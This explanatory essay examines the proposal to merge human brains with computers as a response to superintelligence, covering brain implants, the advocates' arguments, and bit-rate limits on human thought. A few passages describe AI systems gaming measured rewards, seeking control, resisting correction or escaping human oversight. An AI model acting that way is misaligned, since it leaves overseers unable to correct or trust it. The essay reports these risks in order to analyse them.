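# Merging Human Brains with Computers as a Response to Superintelligent Machines

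## What merging with computers means and the argument for it

Merging with computers, known in Silicon Valley as "the merge", is the proposal that people connect their brains to machines so closely that person and machine perceive, think or decide as one system. Its best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016; Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google. Musk and Altman present it mainly as a response to superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. They argue that people will have little say in what happens once machines outthink them, but that merging with the machines may let them keep some influence.

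The proposal builds on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which exist in an early form. A BCI records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain under a computer's control, or does both. Doctors test implanted BCIs mainly on people with paralysis or other medical conditions.

### Neurons, electrodes and decoders

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its junctions with other neurons (synapses), where it makes those neurons more or less likely to fire. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies in which neurons fire, how often and when. For example, when a person means to move a hand to the left, neurons in the motor cortex (the strip of brain surface that directs movement) fire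 in a different pattern than they do for a movement to the right.

Reading a brain means recording its activity and inferring something from it. An electrode, a small electrical contact, registers the voltage changes that spikes cause in the tissue around it. Within about a tenth of a millimetre of a cell, it can detect that cell's individual spikes. On the brain's surface, it registers the pooled activity of many thousands of cells. On the scalp, where electroencephalography (EEG) places its electrodes, bone and skin blur the signal further. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a philosophical survey of AI as a means of improving human thought, makes the usual distinction between invasive BCIs, which need surgery, and non-invasive ones, which do not. Invasive devices give sharper readings, but they risk scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage.

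A program called a decoder turns the recorded signals into cursor movements, words or commands, but it must first be trained on examples. The user watches a target move across a screen and tries to follow it in thought, while the program stores the firing rates at each moment alongside the movement the user was attempting. The simplest decoders then fit a linear rule, v = Wr + b, where r is the list of firing rates over the last few hundredths of a second and v is the velocity of the cursor. Training finds the weights W and the offset b that best reproduce the intended movements. Decoders for speech use neural networks instead, but they also learn from paired examples.

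Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. A device the size of a quarter wirelessly sends signals from the electrodes to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking of where it should go.

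That arrangement only reads from Arbaugh's brain, so he learns what the computer has done by looking at the screen. Writing to the brain means changing its activity to convey information, most commonly by passing a small current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. Erler and Müller call devices that do both "bi-directional" and say they were still at the research stage when they wrote. Neuralink has aimed to do both from early on. After it released a video in April 2021 of a monkey playing the game Pong by thought, Fortune reported that the company aimed to turn thoughts into action and, eventually, to send information from a computer back into the brain.

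### Superintelligence and alignment

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Erler and Müller quote him as defining it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all fields of interest. Bostrom left open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. A chess computer such as Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it excels at only one thing. Advocates of merging hope that a person joined to a sufficiently powerful machine could meet the definition.

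Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results they can measure, and a system may learn to produce those results in ways nobody intended. Developers can correct this in a weak system, but a system that outthinks them might stop them. Much of the appeal of merging is the hope that a machine that was part of a person would share that person's goals, which would avoid the problem altogether.

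### Three uses that are easy to confuse

In an unpublished draft, the researchers Borg and Sandberg distinguished three ways BCIs could affect the future of AI. BCIs could enhance people, merge people with AI, or give AI developers data about what people value.

Enhancement makes a person think better than before, whether or not an AI is involved. Erler and Müller count an intervention as enhancement if it lifts someone's functioning above the normal range or adds an ability people normally lack. They distinguish enhancements from mere tools. A calculator does arithmetic for its owner without making them any better at it. An implant that sharpened attention by stimulating the brain would enhance its user. Arbaugh's kind of implant arguably does too, even though doctors fit it to restore lost abilities, because healthy people cannot move a cursor by thought alone.

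In a merger the AI does part of the thinking, which might not enhance the person at all in Erler and Müller's sense. If the machine solved every hard problem and supplied the answers, the pair would be formidable, but the person would be no more enhanced than someone who owns a calculator.

The remaining use, training AI systems on brain data, requires much less advanced technology. Developers could record the brain activity of people judging an AI system's answers, which would pick up traces of disgust, amusement and boredom that a yes-or-no rating misses. They could also train a model to predict brain recordings along with the sentences people produce, in the hope that it would learn to reason more like people do, or use the recordings to narrow down what people value. These methods only require reading brain activity, perhaps with non-invasive equipment, and leave the person and the machine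 separate, so their success would do little to show that a merger is possible. Researchers would first have to establish which signals correspond to which feelings, and the result may be no better than asking people to score answers from one to ten.

### Degrees of coupling

People can be coupled to machines loosely or tightly, and the loosest forms are old. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats writing as a first fusion of tool and toolmaker, because people who could see their own thoughts on a page could build longer chains of reasoning. The smartphone is also a loose coupling. Its owner relies on it for phone numbers, directions and a good deal of judgement about what to read, but all the information passes through eyes, ears and fingers.

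The next case is an implant that types or moves a cursor in place of the user's fingers. The division of labour is the same as with a keyboard, because the user still decides what to write and the computer still acts only on finished instructions.

A device that took part in thinking would change that division. Ball imagines an AI system that picks up the half-formed connections behind an essay someone wants to write, treats them all as its instruction, and returns a draft in seconds. Alternatively, the system could make the writer aware of links between ideas that they had not noticed. In a sceptical 2017 reply to Musk's plans, MIT Technology Review compared his proposal to the suggestions Google offers as people type, except that they would come in real time and inside the head. Merging in the strict sense begins with such devices, because the machine contributes before the person has finished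 thinking.

In the most extreme forms of merging, devices take over the work of brain tissue. Artificial parts might replace damaged regions, then healthy ones, until little or nothing biological remained. The endpoint is uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. In 2016, Altman called this "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it, according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

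Advocates use the word "merge" for this whole range, which can mislead. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman wrote that the merge "has already started", on the grounds that phones direct what people do, social media feeds set their moods and search engines shape their opinions. He may well be right about these effects, but they have no bearing on whether anyone can build a device that shares in thought.

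### The argument in eight premises

The advocates have made their case in essays, interviews and launch events, a piece at a time. Put in order, it needs eight premises:

1. Superhuman AI is coming, and unaided people would lose control of their future.
2. The narrow link between brain and computer is what holds people back. A person's thoughts reach the machine through a voice or a few fingers, and a faster mind at the other end cannot help with what never reaches it.
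3. Engineers can build a wide link that runs both ways, reading from the brain and writing to it. Some proposals for the hardware involve memristors, circuit elements whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them and which keep their value without power.
4. The link can reach enough people in time, before superhuman AI has settled matters without them.
5. The joined system, meaning the person and the computer coupled to their brain considered together, keeps pace with AI that has no human attached.
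6. The joined system pursues the person's goals, and not goals that came in with the machine.
7. The person survives. Whoever thinks and decides after the merger is the same person who chose it.
8. The people who have joined hold the resulting power. The owners of the hardware, the software and the data centres do not.

These premises imply that people can stay in charge of their future by merging. The stronger claim that merging is the *only* way also requires that no easier route would work, such as aligning AI systems that remain separate from people or agreeing not to build superhuman ones.

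The conclusion needs every premise, so moderate doubts add up. If each of the eight premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. They are not independent, since a wider link would also help the joined system to keep pace, and the figure only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs this many premises. Some failures would also be worse than others. If the link arrives too late, people are roughly where they would have been without it. If it arrives and serves the machine's goals, or the manufacturer's, they are worse off, because something with its own goals has access to their brains.

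### Altman: two species and one team

In his essay, Altman starts from the premise that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless humanity destroys itself first. He reasons that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He reports that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the date of the merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He expects it sooner than most people think, arguing that computing hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

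He welcomes a merger because he expects human beings and superhuman AI to fight unless they become "one team" whose members care about one another's well-being. Both would want to be the dominant species, on this planet and beyond it, and he argues that two species will come into conflict when they want something only one can have. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The other possibility he sees is that humanity serves as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

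The argument depends on whether an AI system would seek dominance. Rivalry between animals is a product of evolution, whereas an AI system's aims come from its training, and alignment research tries to produce a system that does not seek dominance. AI safety researchers offer an argument that supports Altman's position. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a capable system might seek control as a means to whatever aim it had. Conflict is therefore plausible, but it doesn't follow that merging would prevent it. Humans already belong to one species and still fight, and merged people could still fight over scarce resources, or with people who had not merged.

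The argument also doesn't support every kind of merge Altman lists. He says a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Friends remain two separate parties, so only the tighter forms of coupling could turn rivals into one agent.

Altman asserts the first of the eight premises outright and expresses confidence in the third and fourth. His hope for one team depends on the sixth and seventh, that the joined system serves the person's goals and that the person is still there to have them. He doesn't discuss a narrow link holding people back, whether joined people could keep pace with AI working alone, or who would own the equipment, though his conclusion depends on the last two.

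He has since repeated the idea in milder terms. Torres quotes him writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, which develops brain interfaces.

### Musk: the bandwidth problem

Musk used the bootloader image before Altman did. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces it to a tweet of 3 August 2014 in which Musk hoped that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader" for what came after. He founded Neuralink in July 2016. The following year, he gave his fullest account of his reasons to Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*.

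He argued there that AI will surpass human intelligence by a wide margin and that nobody can stop this. He saw a danger that either a small group would monopolise the AI or it would escape control. People communicate with computers very slowly, by typing with two thumbs on a phone, and he expected a fast enough AI to stop interacting with them because they are too slow and "go by itself". The more separate the AI was from people, the more likely it would be to turn on them. A faster connection would make it a further layer of the person's own mind rather than something "other". If everyone who wanted such an extension could have one, billions of "human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future collectively. The alternative, he said, was to end up like a house cat, which he called "a good outcome".

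This version uses all eight premises. The second, about the narrow link, matters most, because Musk derives from it both the danger that AI will go its own way and the remedy. He also explicitly endorsed the fourth, saying that people should not develop digital superintelligence too far before a merged interface is ready. His answer to the eighth is to distribute the technology widely, so that no one holder can dominate the rest. He partly conceded an objection to the fifth. When Urban pointed out that a computer would still think vastly faster than a person whatever the width of the channel, Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That may make it worth pursuing, but it does not establish that merged people would keep up.

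Musk made the same argument to the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018, saying "If you can't beat it, join it," according to Euronews (2019), and he called a high-bandwidth interface that lets people be "symbiotic with AI" the long-term purpose of Neuralink. At the company's public launch in July 2019, he said that merging would be optional and that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", as Vice reported, so his worry does not depend on AI being hostile. Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk-backed Neuralink unveils brain-implant technology* (2019) describes the executives' plan to first help patients with severe brain disorders and later offer healthy people an elective implant, which the company's head surgeon compared to laser eye surgery.

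Critics asked how the crude brain recording of the day would lead to the device Urban described. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2017 that only "a dotted line" joined the two. Erler and Müller find Musk's general reasoning familiar but the details of the augmentation "much less clear". Neuralink has since shown that people can control computers through its implants, which is progress on reading from the brain, one half of the third premise.

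Musk still makes the bandwidth argument. In September 2026 he told Chinese state television that people communicate at about 100 bits a second at most, while computers exchange trillions. He said even a friendly AI that was willing to serve people would find talking to a person like talking to a tree. He argued that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, according to a summary of the interview in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

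Musk has come to expect less from merging, though. In 2017 he expected people joined with computers to make the decisions about the future. By 2019 he was saying that with a good enough interface "we can go along for the ride". In 2026 he told *The Economist* that AI might pass human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten, according to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the interview. He went further that October in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, calling permanent human control unworkable as engineering and comparing humanity's prospects with those of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the conversation. He now rests his hopes on building AI that seeks truth and is curious enough about humanity to want it around. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity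 Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he even saw possible success in humanity's role as a bootloader, since its achievement would include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

If the most prominent advocate of merging means only people as they are now, the old argument for it stands. If he also means people with any technological enhancement, then a high-bandwidth link to computers would improve their position without giving them control, and the eight premises promise more than he still believes merging can deliver.

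### Kurzweil: expansion by nanotechnology

Kurzweil took up the idea of merging decades earlier, more out of hope than fear. In 2003 testimony on nanotechnology, he said that nanobots, robots the size of cells or smaller, would serve as "brain extenders" and improve on surgical implants. In a 2014 talk, he described connecting the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and reasoning, to a synthetic one "in the cloud". Both statements appear in the September 2026 announcement that he had become product and vision adviser to Subsense (2026), a Californian start-up.

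At the event, Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". He described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI, Alexei Oreskovic (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Subsense wants to bring charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, much as a spray delivers allergy medicine, then use magnetic coils in a cap to steer them, stimulate neurons and read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and experimented on mice. The cap on show was a non-working mock-up.

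Kurzweil's dated forecasts help check his confidence. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a profile of him, opened with his predictions that within a couple of decades cell-sized robots would circulate in the bloodstream and enhance the brain, and that people would be able to upload a person's consciousness to a computer. Neither looks likely by 2027, since the company he has just joined is still at the stage of animal experiments. He has also forecast a functioning artificial brain for 2029, a date he said he had given consistently when interviewed for *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013). That forecast concerns only machines, and someone can be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about how fast anyone can connect it to living tissue. This combination is the worst one for the argument about merging, because superhuman AI would arrive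 before people could merge with it.

Kurzweil relies on the second premise, that the present link is too slow, and on the third and fourth, that a better one is feasible and near. He also needs the seventh, because merging cannot expand a person who does not survive it. The threat in the first premise matters less to him, though Torres quotes his warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

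### Doubts about the first premise

The first premise is that superhuman AI is coming and that unaided people would lose control as a result. Critics have questioned both claims.

Erler and Müller thought full superintelligence unlikely in the near term and set it aside. Their examples of superhuman systems were Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which play board games, and general-purpose AI has since advanced so far beyond these that their judgement carries little weight in December 2026. Ball's doubt in Hyperdimensional is more durable. He expects limits on how intelligent any single system can become, but far less of a limit on how many systems there can be, and pictures each person with the equivalent of ten, then a hundred, then a thousand expert employees. People could lose control of a world run by such workforces even if no single system were superintelligent. Ball concludes that augmenting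 the brain is probably the only way to keep up, though he admits that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

Torres objects to describing superintelligence as "coming". Heads of the leading AI companies predict it within about five years, and Torres thinks making it seem inevitable serves the people who make such predictions. Torres calls for boycotts, protests, regulation and the deliberate corruption of training data to stop the project while there is time. Altman's contrary claim, that science eventually does whatever physics permits, is too strong. Physics permits human reproductive cloning, but laws and professional norms have so far held it back. AI is harder to restrain because the commercial and military rewards are larger and software costs almost nothing to copy. Ball argues that a hard limit would need unprecedented surveillance and coercion, which is a reason to expect restraint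 to be difficult but doesn't show that it must fail.

The claim about consequences faces a different objection. If alignment succeeded and separate AI systems reliably did what people asked, people could remain in charge without surgery, as a company's owner stays in charge of staff who all know more than the owner does. Musk answers that even benign AI would leave people behind, because they could not tell it what they wanted, or follow what it was doing, fast enough to matter. The strength of this answer depends on how narrow the link between brain and computer is, and on whether the link or the brain itself limits the speed of communication.

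## Whether the link between brain and computer is the bottleneck

Musk's argument holds only if the link is the slow part of the system, and checking that requires a measure of speed. Engineers use the bit rate, the amount of information a channel carries each second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of eight equally likely options answers three such questions, so it conveys three bits. In general, a choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits.

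### Scoring cursor control

Researchers test cursor implants on a grid of squares. One square lights up at random, the user selects it, and another lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored three participants this way on a 6 × 6 grid, with a formula they describe as conservative:

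bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting. Each wrong selection cancels a right one, because a typist must use another keystroke to delete a mistake. With eight squares and a net rate of one correct selection a second, the rate is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits a second.

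Neuralink scores its users in the same way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, its engineer Bliss Chapman defined the score as the logarithm of the number of targets, multiplied by correct minus incorrect selections and divided by the time. He treats subtracting one from the number of targets as optional, and on a large grid it makes little difference. The company's public version of the test, *Play Webgrid*, also accounts for the number of click types. If the user must also choose among left, right and middle clicks, each selection can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, more bits.

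Chapman's record, which he set by hand, confirms that the definitions agree. He made about 100 correct selections a minute on a 35 × 35 grid of 1,225 squares. The formula gives log₂(1,224) × 100 ÷ 60, or 17.1 bits a second. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* lists the same score as the company's best.

On a 30 × 30 grid of 900 squares, each selection is worth log₂ 899, or 9.81 bits. Someone who makes 69 net correct selections a minute scores 9.81 × 69 ÷ 60, or about 11.3 bits a second. That is close to the 11.32 that Neuralink announced as a record for an implant user in October 2026. SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026), which reported the announcement, did not give the grid size. On the larger grid, 66 selections a minute would have been enough to reach about the same rate.

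For comparison, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reported that its engineers reached about 10 bits a second with a mouse. The best implant user now does about as well as a healthy hand. That is a great deal for someone who is paralysed, but it isn't evidence that the brain could send much more than the hand already conveys. A player needs time to see each target and react to it, and no implant removes that delay. Chapman guessed that it limits performance on this task to somewhere between 20 and 40 bits a second.

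Musk said on the same podcast in 2024 that implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a million within five years. On a 900-square grid, a million bits a second would require about 100,000 correct selections a second. To send data that fast, the user would have to express something quite different from a choice of target.

### Converting speech into bits

In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Converting this speed into bits requires an estimate of how much information a word carries. A letter chosen at random from the alphabet would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but letters in English carry less because readers can guess many of them from the preceding text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated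 in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit. At five letters a word, 75 words a minute is 375 letters a minute, or about 6.3 bits a second. This falls to about 5.5 after subtracting errors as the cursor formula does.

That is somewhat lower than the cursor record, but of the same order of magnitude. Yet Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, say that speech implants far outperform cursor implants for communication. The apparent conflict arises because the figures count different things. Squares on a test grid light up at random, so every hit counts for its full number of bits. Picking a letter from an on-screen keyboard also takes one hit, but adds only about one bit to an English sentence. The fastest typist in Pandarinath and colleagues' trial scored 3.7 bits a second on the grid and typed 39 correct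 characters a minute, which by Shannon's estimate is about 0.65 bits a second of English. A user who spelled out words at 69 letters a minute would produce about 1.2 bits a second, roughly a fifth of the speech participant's rate.

Musk's own figures vary with the way he counts. The 100 bits a second he gave Chinese television in 2026 was a maximum. He told Fridman that a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a whole day. He counted each word or word fragment as a single bit, which is imprecise, but the answer is about right. Someone who speaks 16,000 words in a day produces about 80,000 bits by Shannon's estimate, or just under one bit for each of the day's 86,400 seconds. The low average gives his case little support, because it is low mainly as a result of people spending most of the day asleep, silent or listening. If the link were what held them back, they would presumably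 use it closer to its limit.

### The estimate of ten bits a second

The most direct challenge to Musk comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they collected measurements of human performance spanning most of a century and concluded that people take in, think about and act on information at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. For each task, they estimated how many distinct outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that didn't affect the result. For typing, for instance, they considered which keys a typist pressed but not how hard.

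An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. At one bit a character, that is 10 bits a second. The typist depends on the predictability of English, and slows down sharply when given random letters to copy. To see whether the fingers set the limit, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube and slightly longer to solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he absorbed 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. If his hands were the bottleneck, he should have needed much less time to study the cube than to solve it.

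| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to a talk at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

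"About 10" is a loose summary of these numbers, which differ by a factor of ten. Some of the spread comes from how the bits are counted. The figure for speaking treats language as less predictable than Shannon's estimate does, and at one bit a letter the same speech would come to nearer 13 bits a second. The cube and card figures also include time spent memorising, so they may understate how fast people perceive. Zheng and Meister reply that the card champion had to remember the order for five minutes and still absorbed it at 18 bits a second. This shows that having to remember the order for longer does little to slow people down, but not that memorising it takes no time. A safer summary comes from Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics, who puts human performance below 50 bits a second across very different tasks in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer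 Interfaces*.

The senses carry far more information than behaviour does. A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye together transmit about 1.6 billion. Circuits in the retina compress this before it leaves the eye, but the optic nerve can still carry up to about 100 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister compare a sensory inflow of roughly a billion bits a second with behaviour at 10 bits a second, and call the ratio of 100 million perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits information at about the same rate as a person's behaviour.

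Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a much richer inner life than they can express in real time. They compare it to the impression that the whole visual scene is sharp and colourful, when only the few degrees around the centre of gaze are. People find detail wherever they look, so they suppose they were seeing it all along. Similarly, a person who could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second may feel able to think them all. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

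### What critics answered

Some critics think the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics made a similar point with a calculation. If each of 14 major groups of joints can take just 10 positions, and these are recorded 10 times a second, describing the body's posture requires 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second.

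The calculation sets an upper limit, because it assumes that every joint moves independently and that a joint's position now doesn't help predict its position a tenth of a second later. Bodies don't move like that, so the true figure must be much lower. In any case, signals of this kind would not help Musk. An AI system could use a perfect record of someone's balance to work out how they were standing, but not what they wanted done. Sauerbrei himself found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight", and Paradromics, which is developing its own implant, acknowledged that the result seems to upend the idea that people are limited by their input and output.

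In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) explains how a few choices can produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which practised sequence to start. The rest of the behaviour comes from trained movements, the spinal cord, touch and the mechanics of the cube. Similarly, a few words can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a view of the same room, because the words only have to refer to what the listener already knows.

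Jiang also distinguishes three quantities that people often lump together as "bandwidth": the interface's capacity, which depends on how many neurons it can record; the number of brain states software can distinguish in that recording; and the number of those states the user can select, recognise and confirm as something they mean to express. Progress on one need not bring equal progress on the others. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second for the company's device on a benchmark of its own design. That figure measures how much the hardware and software can carry, and doesn't imply that a user could make 200 bits' worth of decisions in a second.

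More electrodes are still worth having. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* focuses on how much neural data a device must capture to decode accurately what someone is trying to say, which can far exceed the information in the final sentence. Because recordings are noisy, the device needs signals from many neurons to identify one word. Chapman describes the returns as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of channels improves control by about the same amount. He also expects extra channels to make the system more reliable and let users command more kinds of action. However, these gains in accuracy and convenience are much smaller than the increase in electrodes needed to achieve them.

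Jiang's most important reservation is that every measurement in Zheng and Meister's survey came from people using their natural bodies, mostly in tasks with a fixed set of right answers. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist behind that behaviour, and its size is still unknown. Zheng and Meister's best evidence against such a stream is that deliberate thought proceeds one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in sequence, even though weighing them all at once would win more games, and people given two tasks together delay the second until they have dealt with the first. This makes it unlikely that thousands of finished thoughts are waiting to be expressed, but each thought could still contain more than the person manages to put into words.

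### Bostrom's objections

A decade before Zheng and Meister's survey, Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that a high-bandwidth link would do little for a healthy person. He was mainly concerned with information going into the brain. By his figure, the eye already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, where a large area of cortex specialises in extracting meaning from them. He held that the slow step in human thinking is making sense of data, so people would think and learn at about the same pace even if data reached them faster. To change that, engineers would have to upgrade the parts of the brain that interpret data, which make up most of it. A device capable of that would amount to a human-level AI, and it would work just as well outside the skull.

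Bostrom argued that sending meanings directly to a brain, from a computer or another brain, would not avoid the slow step, because brains have no common code. Computers can exchange files because their programs follow the same formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on its genes, its experience and chance. The pattern of firing that stands for "justice" in one brain would therefore mean nothing in another. He also considered whether a brain might learn to read a new stream of signals, as an infant's brain learns to use its eyes. If it could, he suggested, it could instead learn from the same patterns displayed on a screen.

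Neuralink's experience supports his point that brains lack a common code, at least at the level of single cells. Chapman told Fridman that a given electrode channel means something different in each user, because it sits beside a different neuron. Engineers therefore train a decoder on each person, which works for movement because they know where the target is and can match the recording to it. Even for movement, Chapman sees labeling the data as the main difficulty, since he needs to know what the user was attempting from one millisecond to the next. No observer can label a half-formed idea, and sometimes the thinker can't either. Decoding abstract thought may still be possible, but the kind of training examples that made cursor control possible will be much harder to get.

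### Slow output and unspoken thoughts

Advocates have a good answer to Bostrom's point about the eye, which is that Musk complains mainly about getting information out of the brain. People can read a page much faster than they can type one. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and typing at 10. Musk also told Fridman that he listens to recordings at up to twice normal speed when paying attention. At double speed, a 160-word-a-minute talk would convey about 26 bits a second, close to the bottom of the range for reading. The hands and voice do seem to slow people down somewhat.

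These numbers also suggest that if an implant let people express themselves as fast as they read, they would communicate three or four times faster than a good typist does. Many people would pay for that. But the difference between 10 and 40 bits a second is negligible next to the trillions a machine exchanges, so Musk's comparison of a human speaker to a tree would still apply.

A more ambitious reply is that words convey thought poorly. Musk describes speech as "very lossy" compression, in which the speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and the listener tries to rebuild it. Some content does suffer. A witness may recognise a face at once but be unable to describe it well enough for others to identify, and a composer who can hear a chord in her head may have to hunt for it at the piano. A link that carried the face or the chord directly would save a long and frustrating search, even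 if it carried few bits.

This is the best case for a wide link, though it applies to some kinds of thinking more than others. Jiang points out that a brain contains many candidate words, suppressed remarks and abandoned plans at any moment, and reading one of these is different from learning what the person wants to say. If the user has to confirm each item, the link can work only as fast as the user confirms. If the machine acts without confirmation, it may learn a lot about the user, but it is acting without the user's instruction. Musk also concedes that compression is useful because it makes speakers work out what matters most, and he expects people with faster links to become more verbose. People finish forming many of their ideas by putting them into words.

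Telling a machine what to do also doesn't require many bits. Each bit halves the number of possible instructions, so ten seconds at 10 bits a second can pick out one instruction from 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person whose robot predicts likely requests well enough to act on "sip beer". A machine with more information about its user can do more with each word, and it can gather that information through a microphone.

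### A proof the reader cannot follow

Suppose a link of unlimited bandwidth instantly gives someone word-for-word recall of a 300-page mathematical proof in a field they have never studied. The text has perhaps 750,000 characters, or about 750,000 bits by Shannon's estimate, so reading it at 40 bits a second would take a little over five hours. The link saves them that time, but they still don't know whether or why the third lemma follows from the second.

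A specialist might need 5 hours to read the same proof and another 500 to understand it. A perfect link would eliminate the reading time, so the specialist would finish in 500 hours instead of 505, a saving of about one per cent. In practice a link would save somewhat more, because understanding a proof includes turning back to definitions and looking up results, and each search would be quicker. It would not shorten the time the specialist spends trying to see how the relevant lines fit together once they are all in view.

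An advocate could reply that the link should deliver understanding along with the text. That would require altering the reader's brain until the argument made sense to them, which is far harder than transmitting data and depends on what devices can write into the brain. Alternatively, the machine could check the proof itself and report that it is correct, but that report is a single bit, which a screen can display. The person would be told that the theorem is true but would be no better able to judge the machine's work, and could not tell if the machine was wrong.

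By the same distinction, Musk's premise holds for someone with paralysis who knows exactly what they want to say but can't move to say it. They have a transfer problem, and a better link solves it. A designer with a clear picture in mind has a milder version of this problem. But a person trying to direct a machine whose reasoning they can't follow mostly has to work out what to ask for and whether the answer is any good. A faster connection shortens the pauses between these tasks, but the tasks take just as long.

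## What can be read out of a human brain today

Merging would require a link that reads from the brain and writes to it, and reading is more advanced. The first two volunteers in BrainGate, an American research programme, were men who had lost the use of their limbs through spinal cord injuries. They received implants in the motor cortex in 2004 and 2005. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that one of them steered a cursor to between 73 and 95 per cent of its targets, taking 2.5 seconds on average. People have since used implants to type, hold conversations and keep a full-time job.

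### From electrodes to a sentence

One of the most heavily used systems is in the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was 45, paralysed, and very hard to understand when he spoke. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues describe how their team at the University of California, Davis, turned his attempts to speak into text.

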